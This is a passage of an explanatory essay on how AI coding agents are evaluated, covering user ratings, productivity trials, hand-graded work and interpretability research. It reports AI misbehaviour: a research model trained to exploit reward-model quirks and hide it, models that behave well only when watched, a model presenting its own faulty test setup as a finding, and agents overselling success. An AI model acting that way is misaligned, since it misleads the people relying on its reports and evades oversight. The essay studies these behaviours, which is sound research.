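Chen and colleagues report in their main text that satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Their full results show slightly smaller differences, 5.0% higher and 6.9% lower. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%. The fourth test changed how soon the agent summarises older parts of a long session, which can save money. The table shows the full results, with 95% confidence intervals.

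| Change | Real ratings only | Ratings and predictions | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| No plan to visible plan | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| Memory setting | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

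The intervals narrowed by 39.5% on average, which made the results of two of the four tests statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the other parts of the agent, but the interval for the memory setting is too wide to rule out an effect as large as that of the model.

### Why the intervals look too narrow

The reduction in the interval's width is hard to reconcile with the predictor's accuracy. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Yiqun Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show that when unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, the variance of the best estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real ratings. The interval's width therefore falls to √(1 − ρ²) of its original value. The gain can be even smaller in small samples. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), predictions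 help only if the correlation exceeds a certain level, because estimating λ adds error.

PULSE's best predictor, a random forest, had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings. By the formula, that should narrow an interval by about 4%, which with 150 ratings is equivalent to adding roughly 14 more. A 40% narrowing needs a correlation of about 0.8, and the narrowing in the first and third tests would need more than 0.9. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between tests to how well the predictor explained each test's sessions, but correlations that high would be surprising when the overall figure is 0.29.

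With logistic regression, a simpler predictor, the correlation was 0.24 and the intervals narrowed by 4% on average, close to the 3% the formula gives. The random forest's correlation was only slightly higher, but its intervals narrowed ten times as much. The formula assumes that the predictor is independent of the rated sessions, and a possible cause is that the forest was trained on them. Random forests can fit their training examples very closely, so their predictions look much more accurate on those examples than on new ones.

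To measure the correlation, Chen and colleagues trained each predictor on four fifths of the rated sessions and tested it on the rest. They don't report whether they also computed the intervals from held-out predictions. If they used predictions for sessions the forest was trained on, the intervals would be too narrow. This is an inference from the published figures, and rerunning the analysis with held-out predictions would show whether it is correct.

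With a 4% narrowing, the intervals for the newer Claude model and the visible plan would both include zero. The lower satisfaction with GPT-5 would still be significant, as it was with the real ratings alone.

### Ratings compared with benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also compared users' ratings with seven coding benchmarks, matching each one to sessions of a similar kind. The table shows the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, so a positive number means GPT-5 scored higher.

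| Type of task | Change in user ratings | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | 4.01% | 21.8% |
| Fixing continuous integration (automatic checks on new code) | 24.05% | 28.87% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | 7.54% | 1.80% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.07% | 15.81% |
| Deep research | −7.84% | 14.62% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.62% | −0.75% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | 19.0% |

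The abstract describes the two columns as anti-correlated. The printed correlation is −0.18 in the table and −0.11 in the text, but recalculating it from the seven rows gives +0.30. Without the row for continuous integration, it becomes −0.35. Because leaving out one row changes the sign, the correlation can't show that benchmarks and users disagree in general. For the two Claude models, the same calculation gives 0.63, close to the printed 0.66.

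Benchmark scores and user ratings still favored different models on some types of task. GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, while users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven types of task. The two measures differed most on writing code from scratch. Some of these comparisons may rest on as few as 35 ratings, so they are better treated as leads for further study than as settled findings.

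### Satisfaction and productivity

Mozannar and colleagues had warned that preferences were a poor guide to productivity, yet Chen later helped build two systems that measure preference and satisfaction. These measures are practical because a product in daily use can easily collect votes and ratings, while comparing completion times requires people to do similar tasks. However, the proxy metrics Chen had criticised in her work on explanations were also convenient.

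Copilot Arena addresses one likely cause of the earlier mismatch by waiting until both completions are ready before showing either, so users can't penalise a model for being slow. Users still tended to prefer longer completions, but adjusting for length and speed did not change the ranking's broad tiers. Chi and colleagues did not test whether the models that won votes also helped people finish their work sooner, and they advise against using preference as the only measure of quality.

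In the comparison of Copilot with OpenHands, participants solved more tasks with OpenHands, the agent, but were not significantly more satisfied, which is another reason to be cautious about ratings. Their ratings may have been reasonable, because someone who has to maintain code needs to understand it. A rating can therefore reflect something that correctness misses and still be a poor measure of how much work got done.

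In PULSE's rated sessions, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.117 with whether the agent pushed code (sent its changes to a shared repository) and 0.101 with whether it saved changes locally. Neither correlation is likely to be due to chance, but the larger one accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in ratings.

Other signs of productivity are harder to interpret. The agent pushed code in 45% of rated sessions with GPT-5 and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4, which fits GPT-5's lower ratings. Users also sent GPT-5 fewer messages (an average of 13.5, compared with 19.2), which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up. But users who saw the agent's plan also sent fewer messages than those who didn't (13.2, compared with 19.2), and they were slightly more satisfied. Sessions with GPT-5 also had fewer apparent misunderstandings and less unfinished work, but a language model identified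 those problems from what users wrote, so it would have missed them when a user left without complaining. None of these measures shows whether the agent's code was correct.

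## 2025–2026: Objections from cost, automation and AI safety

Chen co-wrote the 2026 position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* with twelve others. It argues that the field should change what it works on. Wang and colleagues say researchers are fixated on what coding agents can do alone and treat a benchmark's difficulty as a proxy for practical value. They hypothesise that the next breakthroughs will come from how agents and people work together.

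They name four qualities a good agent needs and propose a measure for each. Task alignment is how closely the agent's reading of a request matches what the user meant. Steerability is how well the agent changes course when the user intervenes, and adaptability is how much it improves from one session to the next. Verification is how well the user can judge whether the agent's work is correct. Wang and colleagues define it as the expected agreement between the user's verdict s and the true verdict y:

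V = E[A(s, y)],

where A could be 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. Suppose an agent writes ten patches (changes to existing code), six of them correct, and a trusting user accepts all ten. The acceptance rate is 100%, but V is only 0.6. V therefore registers a mistake that a vote or a star rating would miss, though someone first has to establish which patches were correct.

The paper's new evidence for including people in evaluations comes from an evaluation without human participants, based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source projects. For every model examined, more than 15% of the successful patches were over one and a half times as long as the human programmer's patch. Two language models acting as judges both flagged 57% of successful patches as behaving differently from the human version, which doesn't necessarily make them wrong. Longer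 patches probably take longer to review, but Wang and colleagues didn't time any reviewers.

### Cost and delay

Wang and colleagues agree that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, but reply that researchers can use cheaper substitutes, including formulas for code complexity, language models as judges, simulated users, and votes collected during everyday use, as in Copilot Arena. Most of these are also proxy metrics, so they need the same validation against human results that Chen and her co-authors demanded of explanation metrics in 2021.

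Simulated users raise the same doubt as SimEvals about whether the simulation behaves as people do. Wang and colleagues say current simulators are too uniform and too cooperative, and they call the problem unsolved. Work on simulated users still continues. *UserSWE* (2026), for instance, tests coding agents with them, and it cites a paper with the phrase "unreliable proxies for human users" in its title, referring to such simulations.

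The delay in user studies is harder to fix than their expense. In an autumn 2025 lecture, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Chen pointed out that none of the models in the 2024 RealHumanEval study were still used for coding. Any ranking of those models was therefore out of date. The study's finding that time saved doesn't rise in proportion to benchmark scores could still apply to newer models, but only a new study can show whether it does.

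In the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers, developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

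This supports Chen's view that researchers should measure what people achieve with a tool. It also counts against the cheaper methods she later helped to build, because users who misjudge how much time a tool saves may also misjudge the tool when they vote on it or rate it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where AI helped most. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which likely put off more people.

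| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning from the first (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that the new figures understate the gain. Both later confidence intervals include zero, so the trial's results are inconclusive.

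Surveying people is easier, but their answers are hard to trust. In METR's May survey of AI use (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains are this large. Its own staff reported a smaller change in the value of their work than any other subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

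METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. RealHumanEval used fixed tasks, which prevent participants from withholding the ones they would rather give to an AI, but also mean that participants aren't doing their own work.

### Grading finished work by hand

An evaluation can include human judgment without a user study. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported an evaluation of this kind, using 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone, and its code passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could have accepted without changes. Even the four that passed the tests would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, mostly because of missing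 tests, poor documentation or untidy code. The estimates are rough, since the reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied the same idea to its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and staff marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They count 65% as a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output at so short a length that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures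 as a key finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round of testing in November. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but when graded by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

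The gap comes from one employer and a small set of tasks, so it may not hold in other workplaces. Still, it is the kind of gap Chen's studies look for, and Epoch found it without recruiting users or running a control group. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That is a reason for caution about replacing the human graders with language models, one of the savings Wang and colleagues suggest.

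Hand-grading leaves out the user's side of the work. A grader who sees a finished chart doesn't learn how many attempts it took, or whether the user could have spotted an error. Those questions matter less as people hand over whole tasks to AI.

### If agents code alone

The second objection to the position paper is that AI will soon take over coding, so research on collaboration would be needed only for a short time. Wang and colleagues reply that people will still decide what to build and whether the result is acceptable. Many of these decisions depend on taste or on facts that only one person or organisation knows, so people's work shifts from writing code to specifying and checking it.

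Data from 2026 fit this reply so far. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project), a practice known as vibe coding. On the dataset's website (SWE-chat, 2026), a 14-day average of the share of vibe-coded sessions rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% on 4 September.

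In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. The rates were similar when the agent wrote nearly all the code and when users wrote more of it themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The users are early adopters working on public projects, and a language model classified their replies. A correction doesn't always mean that the agent failed, because people often find out what they want by seeing a result they don't want. More importantly for the objection, the dataset consists of conversations, and Baumann and colleagues removed sessions that appeared to come from automated bots. The data can therefore show that people who talk to agents keep correcting them, but not how much work now runs without anyone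 talking to an agent.

For that work, the case for including a human in the evaluation depends on the task. If a team can specify everything it wants from a program and check it automatically, a user study adds little once someone has confirmed that the checks capture what the team wants. But if people will later have to maintain the code, its readability affects them even if they had no part in writing it, so the evaluation should include someone who tries to read it.

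In Epoch's project, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People set the standard and judged that the model met it before they handed over any of the work. So people can be essential to an evaluation even when it shows that they are no longer needed for the work itself. This is a narrower role than the lasting collaboration Wang and colleagues have in mind.

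### Capabilities first

The third objection is that model builders should improve capabilities and leave interaction to product teams. Wang and colleagues answer that they don't oppose scaling, but that agents trained to work alone will work alone. They cite the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when OpenAI trained a model on human preferences and turned a research artefact into a popular chatbot.

The example shows that human feedback can add a great deal to a capable model. It is weaker evidence about which should come first, since GPT-3 had its capabilities before the feedback was added. Some of Chen's own results also favour the objection. Higher-scoring models generally saved RealHumanEval's participants more time, and the choice of model seemed to matter most in PULSE. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, replacing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 raised the score by 17 points without any research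 on interaction.

PULSE's users were less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-5 scored higher on most benchmarks. Better capabilities often help users, but a developer can't assume that a particular new model will help them. This is a good reason to test each model with people before releasing it, but a weaker reason for researchers to shift their effort from capabilities to interaction.

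### What Chen's work says about safety

The papers by Chen discussed here concern decision support and coding, not catastrophic risk. The closest they come is an appendix to the position paper, where Wang and colleagues define safety as preventing harmful, unintended or irreversible behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files or corrupting a codebase. They attribute such failures to poor steerability or verification, and expect agents to behave safely when both work well.

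That is plausible for accidents that a user would recognise and want to stop. Many AI safety researchers also worry about a model that behaves well while people are watching but otherwise pursues a different aim. Such a model could score well on every measure that relies on the user's impression.

Safety researchers have had their own debate about whether interpretability methods are useful, particularly those that try to read a model's internal workings. They have mostly done so without reference to Chen.

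### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or an intention. They commonly judge an SAE by two proxy metrics: how accurately it rebuilds the activations and how few features it needs.

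In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), which tested SAEs on a downstream task, meaning a practical job outside the method's own objective. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts, where classifiers restricted to a small number of SAE features did distinctly worse. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction lost relevant information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this and related work.

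In DeepMind's test, as in the fraud study, a simpler method did at least as well as the specialised one. But DeepMind's test had no human participants. A harmful-prompt detector can run automatically, so its error rate on labelled prompts measures its usefulness fairly directly.

The team later turned this approach into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tasks that stand in for the final goal. This is close to the workflow Chen and her co-authors proposed in 2021. However, the target use case in that workflow is the real problem, whereas researchers who use a proxy task still have to check that success on it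 matters.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead want interpretability to become a way of evaluating models, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, one sound and one brittle. To serve this purpose, interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

Lee and colleagues' main example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. A researcher finds a neuron that causes this, in data where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron may respond to the profession, in which case the model is inferring gender from the job, or it may respond to a gender already given in the text, which is harmless. Only sentences that separate profession from gender can show which is right. Lee and colleagues think many current claims would fail such tests. They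 cite an SAE feature linked to refusing requests, which was identified in chat data but didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

This is mostly a stricter test of faithfulness, in the terms Chen and her co-authors used in 2021. An explanation could pass it without helping anyone, although Lee and colleagues expect rigorous explanations to make models easier to repair.

### Searching for a planted objective

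Anthropic's auditing exercise is the closest thing in this debate to one of Chen's user studies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. They taught it about fictional quirks in those scorers, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit these quirks and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the model's objective then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause.

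Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, probing conversations and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Because there were only four teams and their access differed in several ways at once, the exercise can't show how much the SAEs contributed. It does show that people can uncover a hidden objective under favourable conditions, which no score computed on an SAE alone could establish.

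As in the imaginary tennis racket study, the organisers already knew what the flaw was. An objective planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

### Two separate demands

Chen argues that researchers should show that a method helps with a downstream task and should include people in the test. The DeepMind team accepted the first requirement but not the second, which is reasonable for a prompt detector. Whether a test needs people depends on whether a person has to interpret the method's output. When software acts on the output directly, researchers can measure the result directly too. But when an auditor has to read a list of features and decide whether a model is safe to release, the auditor can misread the list, as the crowdworkers misused the SHAP highlights, and a test without auditors would miss that error.

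Some researchers would resist even the first demand, to define a target use case, because basic understanding can pay off before anyone can name a use for it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with cathode-ray tubes, and doctors were using them to look at bones within months. Medicine would have been worse off if he had been required to define a use case first. Chen and her co-authors use the X-ray as their model of a good diagnostic, but they describe it at a stage when doctors already know what it is for. The counter-argument is that most promising lines of research don't prove as useful as X-rays, and a downstream test is one of the few ways to find that out early. Nanda and colleagues compromise by allowing open-ended exploration within a time limit.

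Rare and hidden failures are a more serious problem for evaluation based on ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, 1,000 sessions would contain 18 cases. If users rated 5% of sessions, as in PULSE, they would rate about one of them, and a user who believed the agent's claim might well give it five stars.

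Security flaws are just as easy to overlook. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in SWE-chat's vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Users kept 65% of the agent's code when vibe coding and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. A developer who judged agents by how much of their code people kept would count it as a success in either case.
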